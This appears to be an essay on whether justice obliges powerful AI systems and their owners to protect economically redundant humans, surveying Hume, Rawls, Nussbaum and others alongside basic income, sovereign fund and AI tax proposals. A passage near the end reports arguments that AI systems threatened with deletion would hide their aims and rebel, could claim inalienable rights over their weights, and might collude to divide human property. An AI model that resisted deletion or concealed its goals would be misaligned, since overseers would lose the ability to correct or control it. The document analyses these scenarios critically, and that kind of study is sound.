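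In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac (2015) concluded that Hume's "humanity" would not give the vulnerable enough protection. People can feel for anyone, including animals and characters in plays, but they mostly act for those close to them. They can easily assume that a distant sufferer has someone nearer to help. Even among friends and neighbours, kindness is usually admirable but not required.

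Zagorac notes that Hume, who left the powerless outside justice, still thought that parents have a duty to care for their children and that rich people have an obligation to share their surplus with those in need. So even on Hume's view, poor people have a moral complaint against wealthy human owners.

Hume's account of property also gives the state a reason to act. He held that people should keep what they produce because this encourages them to work. A machine does not need to own its output to keep working. If machines produced nearly everything, rules designed to reward human effort might no longer serve the public, and by Hume's test the state should change them. Investors would still need some reward, so this is a better argument for taxing machine income than for confiscating it.

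### Morality as a bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest. If two farmers can each produce 10 alone and 30 together, both gain by cooperating and splitting the extra 10. They need to trust each other to do this, so each has reason to become someone who keeps agreements. But if one farmer can produce 1,000 alone and no more with the other's help, there is nothing extra to split and no reason to agree on anything. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". If machines no longer gained anything from cooperating with ordinary people, this morality would exclude ordinary people too.

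Eggers explains in *Applied ethics* that modern contract theorists have a purely hypothetical agreement in mind, so their theories need not exclude small children or comatose patients merely because they can't consent. But someone with nothing to offer has a weak bargaining position even in a hypothetical negotiation.

Gauthier did add a safeguard, adapted from John Locke. Nobody may improve their own position by making someone else worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. A master can't beat a slave, offer to stop in return for work, and call the result a fair bargain. The same rule would forbid an AI to seize farmland and then sell people the crops. But Gauthier's reason for obeying the rule is that others will then cooperate willingly, so a party that doesn't need their cooperation has no such reason to obey it.

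Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out what happens without that safeguard. In negotiations, each side can count on getting at least what it would have if the talks failed. If the AI could then take people's land or energy, that minimum might be much less than people had before AI existed. People could accept a peaceful deal that left both sides better off than a conflict would, and still be worse off than if they had never met the AI.

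In the model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. An AI that needs nothing from people and doesn't care about them would leave them that tenth only if they could otherwise destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce. The more it can produce, the smaller the fraction a given amount of damage would destroy.

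People without that kind of leverage depend on the AI's concern for them, much like Hume's creatures. Mohseni represents this concern as the weight *w* that the AI puts on human well-being, with the rest of the weight on its own goal. If the AI needs nothing from people and decides the division alone, people stay as well off as before only if:

w / (1 − w) ≥ 2.718 × κ / s

Here κ is how much of its goal the AI could achieve with all the resources, and *s* is how productive resources are in human hands compared with before. If both are 10, the AI has to put at least 73 percent of the weight on people. If κ rises to 1,000 and *s* stays at 10, the minimum rises to 99.6 percent. The percentages depend on the units used to measure the two kinds of benefit, but in any fixed units the required weight approaches 100 percent as κ grows.

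This is less hopeful than the earlier point that even slight concern might lead an AI to leave Earth some sunlight. It depends on what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that the more capable an AI is, the more it gets out of each extra unit of resources, relative to what people would get from it. By contrast, an AI whose only goal was to run one hospital well would soon have all it needed. If better technology raised *s* as fast as κ, the required weight would not rise.

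### Claims that do not depend on usefulness

In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), Allen Buchanan objected to basing rights on people's ability to contribute or retaliate. He argued that people have basic rights because of what they are, for example beings who have needs and can reason.

If rights depended on contribution, a woman in a town where firms still hire people would have rights, while an equally able woman in a town where machines do all the work would not.

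Buchanan also pointed out that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how others have organised the economy. If only contributors had claims of justice, a powerful group could redesign work so that most people had nothing to offer. It would then owe them nothing, and they would have no grounds to call the redesign unjust. This is a strong objection to making rights depend on contribution, though it doesn't give a superintelligence any selfish reason to respect those rights.

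John Rawls gave the standard answer to the argument that, because rights depend on what a being is, a superior being has more of them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he compared people to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it however near they are to the centre. In the same way, everyone with at least a minimum capacity for moral reasoning has equal basic rights, and being better at it does not bring more. On this view, people would keep those rights however clever machines became. The difficulty is justifying the size of the circle. A superintelligence could draw a smaller one around abilities that only it had, but it would need a better reason for doing so than its own advantage.

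### Vulnerability as a source of duty

Hume thought that justice ends where one side becomes too weak to resist. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued nearly the opposite: people have a special responsibility to protect anyone who is especially vulnerable to their choices. He thought this responsibility explained duties usually traced to promises or family ties. A doctor, for example, has a duty to a patient mainly because the patient's health depends on what the doctor does. On this view, the duty to protect people would grow with the power of superintelligent systems, and most of it would fall on whoever controlled what people needed.

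Taken without limits, the principle covers too much. A shopkeeper is vulnerable to a better shop across the street, but the new shop has no duty to close. Goodin's account of exploitable dependence helps to separate such cases. A relationship of this kind has four features:

- one side has much more power than the other;
- the weaker side needs something to protect its vital interests;
- it can get this only from the stronger side;
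- the stronger side can give or withhold it as it likes.

The shopkeeper can find other work or claim benefits, so the third feature is missing. A person with no wage, whose food and housing all come from one AI company, would be in a relationship with all four features. Removing any one would help. For example, a legal right to an income would take away the company's discretion, and competing suppliers would give the person somewhere else to go. Goodin's theory therefore supports making people less dependent as well as treating them well while they depend on others.

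Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that social-contract theories confuse the question of who makes the rules with the question of whom the rules are for. Because these theories assume that roughly equal people make the rules for mutual advantage, they leave out people with severe disabilities, people in poor countries and animals, or consider them only later. One of Nussbaum's examples is Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Sesha has severe cognitive and physical disabilities and will never support herself through work, but she loves music and the company of her family. Nussbaum thought it absurd to exclude her from questions of justice.

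She proposed that every society should bring each of its members up to a minimum level of ten central capabilities. Life and bodily health are on the list, and so are play, friendship and some control over one's surroundings. This asks for more than survival. It would not be enough for machines to keep people safe and well fed if people had no say in how they lived. (Like Frankfurt's idea of having enough, the minimum allows others to have far more.)

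Her proposal could be very expensive if some people need endless resources to reach the minimum. That is a serious problem for a poor country today, but a much smaller one for an economy that machines have made many times richer.

### Choosing rules without knowing one's place

Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would be, a condition he called the veil of ignorance. *Contractualism and Animals* describes these people as knowing the general truths of psychology and economics but not their own particular qualities, such as their intelligence. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and would accept economic inequality only if it made the worst-off group as well off as possible.

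Suppose the choice is between three ways to run an automated economy in which a tenth of the people own the machines.

| | Income of each owner | Income of everyone else | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners keep everything | 1,000 | 5 | 104.5 |
| Owners pay high taxes | 300 | 40 | 66 |
| Everyone receives the same | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Rawls's rule selects high taxes, because the worst-off people then have 40. The economist John Harsanyi (1975) objected that a rational chooser would maximise average well-being rather than consider only the worst position. If well-being rose in proportion to income, the best average would come from letting the owners keep everything. But if each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, high taxes produce the best average too. Rawls and Harsanyi can therefore easily recommend the same policy when most people would otherwise have next to nothing.

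*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies the veil of ignorance to AI. It suggests that people would choose different principles for different kinds of AI, but would probably rule out anything that benefits nobody. Under a more demanding principle, AI would count as aligned with human values only if it benefited the world's worst-off people. By that standard, an AI that served its owner faithfully while people elsewhere lost their livelihoods would not be aligned.

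Although Rawls disagreed with Hume about what fairness requires, he too wrote about people with roughly similar powers, none of whom could dominate the rest. His veil of ignorance shows what fair rules would look like, but not that a being able to dominate everyone has a reason to choose rules from behind it.

### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) made a related case from self-interest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Nobody yet knows which country or company will control the most powerful AI. The United States and China could therefore agree that whichever of them gains control first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argued that a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources is worth more to each side than a 20 percent chance of getting everything.

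A guaranteed 20 percent share is worth more than a one-in-five chance of everything, because the first 20 percent pays for the most important things. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, with the whole counting as 1. The guaranteed share is then worth about 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the gamble.

The terms get worse for the weaker side as the winner becomes clearer. On the same assumption, a side with a 50 percent chance of winning would accept any guaranteed share above 25 percent. With a 90 percent chance, it would demand more than 81 percent, and if it were certain of winning, it would accept only the whole. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse think the opportunity to make such deals could disappear early.

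Rawls's choosers have to consider everyone because they don't know whether they will be poor, but a real government knows whether it has any chance of winning the AI race. A country with no advanced AI industry, or a person who owns nothing, has little to trade for a share of the winner's gains. People who own nothing would need a state to bargain for them, or negotiators who cared about fairness. The deal would also have to bind the winner afterwards, when it would have the most to gain by breaking it.

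### Food when there is not enough

If machines and people compete for land, people need food at a minimum. Hume thought that hunger overrides property rights. Nobody blames shipwrecked people for grabbing whatever will save them, and he did not think famished people would commit a crime by dividing bread equally by force. He observed that governments open granaries without the owners' consent even when the need is less urgent.

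This gives hungry people a defence against a charge of theft, but it does not oblige anyone to feed them. If property rules lapse for everyone, the strongest are most likely to end up with the bread. Weak people are better off if a government opens the granary and keeps the rest of the law in force.

In the 1803 edition of his *Essay*, Malthus wrote that someone who can't get food from his parents, and whose labour society does not want, has "no claim of right to the smallest portion of food". He compared the world to a feast with no empty place. If the guests make room for one newcomer out of pity, more arrive, and soon there is not enough for anyone. Malthus removed the passage from later editions but continued to oppose a legal right to poor relief.

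Malthus's description almost exactly fits people whom machines have replaced, since society would not want their labour. But his argument assumes that relief makes the population grow, and birth rates have since fallen below replacement in most rich countries, including those with generous benefits. His warning now applies better to AI systems, because a promise to support every copy could use up any amount of land and energy.

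In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that subsistence is as basic a right as physical security, because nobody can enjoy any other right without it. Starving people can't make much use of free speech, and others can easily force them to give it up. He imagined a village landowner who employs local men to grow black beans, then signs a contract to grow flowers for export instead. The flowers need less labour and replace a food crop, so the landowner dismisses some of the men and the price of beans rises. One dismissed worker can't afford them, and his children become malnourished.

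In Shue's example of a village where a contract to grow flowers leaves people without enough food, nobody steals or breaks a promise. If the land were used for a server farm instead, the harm would be the same sort as in Barnett's account of falling wages. Shue concluded that the law should not leave people's survival exposed to such contracts. He divided the duty to secure subsistence into three parts: to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from others who would, and to help those who have lost it. The company that wants the land can carry out the duty to avoid depriving people, while protection usually takes a state. Taxes on anyone with a surplus can pay for help.

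In *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974), the ecologist Garrett Hardin compared a rich country to a lifeboat carrying fifty people, with room for ten more and a hundred others swimming around it. Taking everyone aboard would sink the boat. Taking ten would use up the safety margin and still require choosing which ten. Hardin thought the people in the boat should admit nobody, and that rich countries should treat poor ones the same way.

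Onora O'Neill replied in *Lifeboat Earth* (1975) that much depends on how well equipped the boat is. If it has too little food and water, some people will die whatever anyone does. If it has enough for everyone but some passengers withhold it, she argued, they kill those who go without, and owning the supplies does not excuse them.

An economy that could feed everyone but used the land for computers would be like a lifeboat with enough supplies for everyone aboard. Crops cover only about an eighth of the world's land, so protecting the food supply would leave most land available for other purposes. Hardin's lifeboat argument would apply if there weren't enough for everyone to survive, but a machine owner who merely wants to grow faster can't use it.

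### The case against protecting the less able

Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", thought public help for the poor did harm in the long run. In *Social Statics* (1851), he described the "shoulderings aside of the weak by the strong" as part of a larger benevolence, because he believed hardship disciplined people and gradually improved humanity. In *The Man Versus the State* (1884), he argued that parents rightly give most to the children who can do least, but that a species would die out if it treated its adults the same way. He accepted private charity but opposed state aid.

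Spencer's basic rule was that everyone may do as they like as long as they don't infringe the equal freedom of others. This excludes force and fraud, so he did not approve of whatever the strong do, as people sometimes think. In *Social Statics* he also rejected private ownership of land, because if a few people could own the whole surface of the earth, everyone else would be trespassing wherever they stood. He later abandoned this view, but it is a good answer to anyone who cites him to defend machines that outbid people for all the land.

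The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave the best-known reply in *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). The fittest organisms are only those that survive best in their surroundings. If the climate cooled enough, those might be lichens, so fitness in this sense doesn't show moral worth. Huxley thought ethics should aim at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive".

Machine competition also removes the benefit that Spencer expected from hardship. He defended hardship because he believed it would make later generations of humans more capable and more considerate. But people who lose their livelihoods to machines do not become better adapted by going hungry, and their suffering does not improve anyone else.

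A modern argument for giving the machines more avoids these objections. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2021), considers minds that could get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would have a reason to give such minds everything. The argument applies only if the machines have well-being, which nobody knows how to establish.

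Even then, protecting people could take only a tiny share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom compared giving all resources to such minds with giving them 99.99 percent and leaving humans 0.01 percent. Total well-being would be almost as high with the second split, and in an enormously rich future the humans could still live extremely well. Anyone unsure which moral theory is right would therefore have a strong reason to leave people a small share. That reason would be weaker if resources were so scarce that a small share meant starvation.

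### How people treat weaker animals

People who ask a superintelligence to protect the weak have a poor record of doing so themselves. Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after lives spent in cramped sheds. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues (2018) estimated that wild mammals make up only about 4 percent of all mammals by weight, and livestock and humans make up the rest. Most wild animals lost their habitats because people had another use for the land, and the main danger machines would pose to people is that they would displace them for the same reason.

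Contract theorists have a reason to treat humans differently from animals such as chickens. *Contractualism on animals* explains that if morality is a set of rules for rational agents to agree on, then only rational agents have basic rights. Humans can give reasons and keep agreements, which chickens can't do, so a superintelligence that accepted this view would have to recognize that humans have basic rights.

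But a mind that could plan for centuries and check a thousand arguments in a second might see little difference between a human and a chicken. A human who told it that reasoning was what mattered would be appealing to an ability that humans have only slightly by comparison. If the minimum for protection is where Rawls put it, humans can't be excluded for reasoning less well, but people chose that minimum and set it just below their own level.

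Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that equal interests deserve equal weight whatever the species, so pain matters as much in a pig as in a person of low intelligence. This principle would protect humans from machines, but it would also require people to change how they treat pigs. Anyone who rejects that change needs another reason why a superintelligence's greater ability should not entitle it to treat us as we treat pigs.

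Humans don't lose their claim to protection just because they fail to protect weaker animals. A burglar whose own house is burgled has still been wronged. It would also be strange to deny protection to all of humanity because of factory farms, since that would include children and vegetarians. But factory farming does matter as evidence, because it suggests that intelligent beings can understand another creature's suffering, say they oppose it, and still cause it when convenient.

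### Whether artificial persons could share a system of justice with us

The discussion so far has mostly treated the machines as tools or threats. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether some could become members of a just society. They start from Rawls's later view that a person, for political purposes, is anyone with two moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and be moved to keep them. The second is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life.

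Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI could have both moral powers without feeling anything. They don't think feeling is irrelevant, but they doubt that it secures much respect. They remark that nobody really disputes that pigs are sentient, "but it doesn't do them much good". Their emphasis on reasoning also gives humans a firm claim, since people would keep both powers however far machines surpassed them.

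Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that today's AI systems lack the two powers and that developers would have to build in the missing abilities deliberately. The systems understand a great deal about morality but do not act on it consistently enough. If developers succeeded, a system with a stable sense of justice could have duties to people as well as claims on them, and those duties could include protecting the weak.

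Giving artificial persons exactly the same rights as humans would cause trouble because they could copy themselves. Suppose a million people and one artificial person each have an equal claim to land, energy and a vote. After the artificial person and its copies have doubled in number twenty times, there are slightly more than a million of them, so humans are in the minority and their combined share has fallen by more than half. Requiring copies to divide the original's share and single vote would prevent this, but it would also treat persons differently according to how they came into existence.

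Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore reject a simple extension of human rights and call for a new political philosophy. They leave open whether people and artificial persons should live under one constitution or form two societies with something like a treaty between them. Some legislators want to settle the matter in advance, and since 2022 a dozen American states have considered bills that would deny legal personhood to AI systems.

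Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take Hume's problem seriously. An artificial person might run many copies at once, live indefinitely and need no food, so it might not need to cooperate with humans at all. They quote Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in a city. But they argue that fairness would still have meaning even if one side could do without the other. They use the philosopher G. A. Cohen's (2003) argument that any principle which depends on facts rests on a deeper one which does not. If rules of property make sense only between people of similar strength, something more basic must explain why they make sense there, such as the idea that everyone's life matters. That idea could still apply between unequals, though it would call for different rules.

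In November 2026, Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* proposed terms for an agreement between people and AI systems. Like Salib and Goldstein, she expects systems threatened with deletion to hide their aims and eventually rebel. Her contract would make deletion a crime and give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and of the computing power it needs to exist. In return, AI systems would pay taxes and answer for their crimes in court.

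Guaranteeing machines computing power in effect gives them a right to subsistence. A fair contract would need to give people an equally firm right to food and the land that produces it. Otherwise, in a shortage, the law would protect the electricity supply for servers more strongly than the land families farm.

Sekatskaya gives several reasons why a superintelligence might keep to the contract after it no longer had to. Different AI systems could police each other, and a war would endanger the power grids and chip factories that people run. But people's work there would lose its value once robots could do it, and Mohseni predicts that mutual advantage stops protecting people at that point. AI systems that police each other might also agree to divide up what people own.

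Her better reason is that an AI that truly cared about humans would refuse to edit that concern out of itself. Someone who loves babies would likewise refuse a pill that would stop them from caring about babies, even for a reward and even if nobody would ever find out, because they can see what they would do afterwards. The argument leaves open how to give an AI such concern, and how to tell real concern from a convincing imitation.

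It also doesn't cover a population of many systems. Even if no caring AI took the pill, systems that used fewer resources on people would have more left to copy themselves, and they could come to outnumber the rest. Mohseni finds that concern for people survives this kind of competition only while someone reliably penalizes uncaring systems. For example, developers might retire them, or customers might refuse to use them.

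## Ways to secure a living without wages, and whether they would last

People who can't count on the goodwill of AI systems or their owners would need an income secured by law or property rights. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sorted the main proposals by how much control each would give ordinary people over the machines and companies that produce the income.

| Arrangement | What a person receives | Who controls the capital |
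|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | Its owners |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash | Its owners, subject to taxes and regulation |
| Universal basic services | Free housing, food, healthcare and so on | Its owners, subject to taxes and regulation |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services paid for by a state-owned fund | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets in their own name | The person, as a shareholder |
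| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment they can shut down | The person, directly |

Under basic income or basic services, citizens can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also lets the state vote as a shareholder, and the fund collects dividends wherever the companies move. With basic capital, people collect the dividends and cast the shareholder votes themselves, though a fund that votes as one large shareholder might still change a company's behaviour more than millions of small shareholders could.

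Trammell and Ho compare the choice between cash and capital to the older argument over cash and food stamps. People who receive cash can buy shares with it or spend it on something else. But the state might still have reasons to give people shares instead. People who are used to earning a living might save too little. Widely held shares might also protect people who own none, by making it harder for a few owners to dominate politics. And a large fund can buy stakes in private companies that small savers can't invest in.

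### How existing schemes have fared

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, but inflation had cut the value of that amount by about 70 percent.

The state constitution has protected the fund's capital since 1976, but only an ordinary law provides for the dividend. The fund now holds more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half the money for dividends. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature has to approve the payment annually. The formula still in law would have paid more than $3,500 in 2025. Most of the money the state draws from the fund now pays for public services rather than dividends.

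Norway's oil fund passed $2 trillion in 2025, or roughly $360,000 per Norwegian. The government's guideline is that spending from the fund should average no more than its expected return after inflation, currently estimated at 3 percent, or nearly $11,000 per person a year. Norwegians receive the money as healthcare, schools and other services rather than as individual payments.

How well a public fund protects people depends on how well the government runs it. Around 1990, the Pacific island of Nauru had a fund worth more than A$1 billion from selling phosphate. Its governments overspent and made bad investments, including in a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, and lost nearly all of the money within about fifteen years.

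Giving people assets directly avoids this problem but creates others. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were rising more than twentyfold a year, many people sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of buyers ended up with the best companies. A ban on selling would have prevented this, but would also have stopped people from raising money when they needed it most.

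The United States now has a very small form of basic capital. A 2025 law puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the child can't withdraw it before turning 18. At a return of 7 percent after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by age 18. Withdrawing 3 percent would then provide about $100 a year.

### The cost of a subsistence income

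The American government's poverty guideline for 2025 was $15,650 for a person living alone. Paying that to all 342 million residents would cost about $5.4 trillion, or 17 percent of a GDP of roughly $31 trillion. All American taxes together raise about 25 percent of GDP.

People who share a home need less money per person, so the guideline adds only $5,500 for each additional member of a household. Payments on that scale would cost about 10 percent of GDP, but two people would lose money by moving in together.

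Growth would make support much cheaper, as long as higher land costs didn't absorb the gain. If output were ten times as large and the necessities of life cost the same, the full payment would take only 1.7 percent of GDP. But competition for land might raise the price of food and rent. If these made up half of a poor person's budget and became ten times as expensive, the payment would have to be 5.5 times as large and would take about 9.5 percent of GDP.

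To pay the same income from a fund at Norway's withdrawal rate of 3 percent, the United States would need about $178 trillion, roughly the current net worth of all American households. If the economy and household wealth were ten times as large, the same fund would equal about a tenth of household wealth. A government that started buying shares now would need a long time before it could support everyone from them, but its holdings would grow with the economy.

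### Taxes when few people earn wages

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, asked what would replace those taxes if machines did nearly all of it. They first calculated the most that a wage tax could ever raise:

maximum revenue / output = s / (1 + ε·s)

Suppose ε, which measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay, is 0.5. If the labour share, s, is 60 percent, wage taxes could raise at most 46 percent of output. If it is 20 percent, the maximum is 18 percent, less than American governments collect now. If it is 5 percent, the maximum is under 5 percent.

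In a much larger economy, even that could be a lot of money, but raising it would require taxing the few remaining wage earners at about 98 percent.

Korinek and Lockwood would therefore shift taxation to consumption while people are still the main consumers. Owners as well as workers pay a consumption tax whenever they buy something for themselves. The tax also leaves the return on saving unchanged. With a 25 percent sales tax, $100 buys goods priced at $80. If an owner invests the $100 at 10 percent for a year, the resulting $110 buys goods priced at $88, which is still 10 percent more. A 50 percent tax on the investment income would cut that gain to 5 percent, so people would invest less and there would be fewer machines to tax later.

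Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent would replace all current American taxes. Paying for the subsistence income as well would raise the rate to around 63 percent, unless that income replaced existing benefits. At such rates people have more reason to evade the tax or to do for themselves what they would otherwise pay for. Korinek and Lockwood find that once the consumption tax can't go any higher, some tax on capital income becomes worthwhile even though it reduces investment.

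They would also tax rents more heavily, meaning income beyond what is needed to get someone to supply something. A tax on land, for example, doesn't reduce the supply of land. It would be especially useful if machines bid up the price of land, because it would raise the most money when people without land were worst off. Monopoly profits are another target, but tax officials would struggle to distinguish them from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

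Even consumption taxes lose their base if the economy stops producing mainly for people. A few owners might have everything they want and reinvest the rest of their income, or AI systems might use resources for purposes of their own. If human consumption fell to a tenth of output, a government that wanted to collect 25 percent of output would have to tax consumption at 250 percent.

Korinek and Lockwood compare the remaining option, taxing the machines' capital directly, to harvesting a growing tree, since a bigger harvest today leaves a smaller tree. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate on the capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at about 4 percent.

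Suppose AI systems own capital worth 100, and it grows by 20 percent a year before tax. A 4 percent tax on the year-end total of 120 yields 4.8 in the first year and lets the capital grow by 15 percent. A 10 percent tax yields 12 but slows growth to 8 percent. The lower tax brings in more each year from about the fifteenth year. If people are less willing to accept less income now for more later, the best rate in a similar example rises to about 11 percent.

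The model has no minimum income, so the tax calculated from it could raise too little to keep everyone alive in the early years. A real government would have to set the tax high enough to feed people first. The model also assumes that AI systems pay their taxes and that a government acting for people collects them.

Even governments with that power may find it hard to tax companies that can leave. A country that raised its corporate taxes alone could lose the businesses it wanted to tax, and a country with no AI companies would have little to tax. Public ownership helps with both problems, since a fund can buy shares in foreign companies and keep them when the companies move. Korinek and Lockwood recommend sovereign wealth funds and basic capital as preparation, along with windfall clauses, which are promises by companies to share exceptionally high profits.

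In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on each use of an AI model, which the buyer would pay at the point of sale. Korinek and Lockwood think such a tax suits the period when people are still the main consumers, provided businesses are exempt, because taxing business use would discourage firms from producing things in the cheapest way. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save taxes on robots and computing hardware for the later period, when taxing consumption no longer works.

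### What AI companies propose

Several AI companies now favour some form of redistribution but differ on the method. According to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*, OpenAI wants governments to rely less on taxing pay and more on taxing profits and capital gains. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that long-term income support for much of the workforce will probably be necessary if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. Sam Altman of OpenAI told *The Atlantic* in May 2026 that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and would rather give people an ownership stake.

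In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic recommends better unemployment insurance for milder disruption but says it is less certain what to do in an extreme case. These statements don't bind anyone. They would matter more if AI companies put shares into a public fund before anyone knew what the shares were worth.

The most systematic comparison of policies is Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI*. It evaluates 24 measures on work, welfare and taxation under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. An automated system of several agents carried out the evaluation. The paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy, based on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

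A negative income tax pays people whose earnings fall below a certain level:

payment = G − t × earnings

Under a negative income tax, G is the payment to a person with no earnings, and t is the fraction of each dollar earned that is subtracted from that payment. If G is $15,650 and t is 50 percent, someone who earns $10,000 receives a payment of $10,650, and payments stop at earnings of $31,300. A basic income of $15,650 with a 50 percent tax on earnings up to $31,300 would leave everyone in that range with the same amount of money. The negative income tax just avoids paying and taxing the same people separately.

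This scheme suits a government that doesn't know how many jobs AI will replace. If a tenth of Americans had no earnings and everyone else was above the cut-off, it would cost 1.7 percent of GDP. If nobody earned anything, it would become a full basic income without any new law and cost 17 percent. The main drawback is that people keep only half of what they earn, which gives them less reason to work. Recipients worked somewhat less in American experiments between 1968 and 1982, but that matters much less if employers no longer want their labour.

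In a shorter essay with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), the Google DeepMind economists Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for their effects on people's welfare and resilience, their effects on people's agency and democratic power, how well they hold up across different scenarios, and their feasibility. The essay appears on the website of the DeepMind Institute, whose publications are not Google's official view, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

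Automated scoring can show which policies do well under many assumptions, but it can't establish that the assumptions are right. A negative income tax also gives people no ownership. Even if it worked well in every economic scenario, a later government could easily repeal it, much as Alaska's governor halved the dividend with a veto.

### Whether states look after people they do not need

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in people largely because people make money for them. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has good reason to build schools, keep courts honest and help people start businesses. If AI systems did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, the state would lose that reason. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody powerful would have a financial reason to fund the schools.

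The name comes from the resource curse, a tendency for countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more poverty and worse government. Their rulers can earn money from these resources without a healthy or educated population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and rulers who rely on it still need some workers, soldiers and officials. With AI, they might need none of these people, and the technology would keep improving.

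Drago and Laine also point to older technologies that changed who had power. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small elite who fought from chariots. Iron was common enough to arm infantry armies, and according to research they cite, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. They conclude that people should deliberately develop AI that makes ordinary workers more useful, rather than rely on redistribution after workers have lost their value. This would help only as long as a person with an AI tool could do something the AI could not do alone.

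*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because all three needed people to take part. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Ideas and customs spread through human minds, so those that badly harm their followers tend to lose them. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and increasingly passed ideas to each other, an idea could spread even if it was bad for people.

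Each loss would make the others worse. Companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on changing the law, and AI-written media could persuade voters that the change was fair. People could lose their influence, perhaps permanently, without any AI system rebelling or breaking a law. The argument is persuasive about which way the pressure would push, but it includes no way to measure how strong that pressure would be. People would also see some of this happening and could respond while they still had votes.

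### Oil states and the history of the vote

Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

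Eibl and Hertog explain the difference mainly by the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south and had to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from rulers with advanced AI, since surveillance could expose a revolt early and armed drones could defeat it. A ruler who became generous out of fear could also stop once the danger had passed.

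The wider evidence for a resource curse is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, some back to 1800, and found that growing resource income did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and started receiving most of the profits. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether AI income goes straight to rulers or first to many private owners whom the state has to tax.

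Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy did not. Norway, the best-known example, had a stable democracy and an honest civil service decades before it found oil. This is encouraging for other established democracies, but Norway has always needed its workers. Most Norwegians have jobs, and oil provides only about 30 percent of the state's revenue.

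In Qatar, foreigners make up well over four fifths of the population and do nearly all private-sector work. Citizens receive free healthcare, education and secure government jobs, while the foreigners who build the stadiums can claim very little. The state is much more generous to its citizens than to the people whose labour it needs most, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Drago and Laine's theory. But Qatar's citizens are few, and many have family or tribal ties to its rulers, which most people would not have with the owners of AI companies.

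The history of voting also bears on whether powerful people share power only when they have to. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites extended the vote to prevent revolutions. In their account, elites could have broken a promise of higher wages or relief once the crowds went home, whereas the vote let poor people defend their gains later. In support, Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries.

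Armies needed ordinary men too. Swedish campaigners for suffrage used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote".

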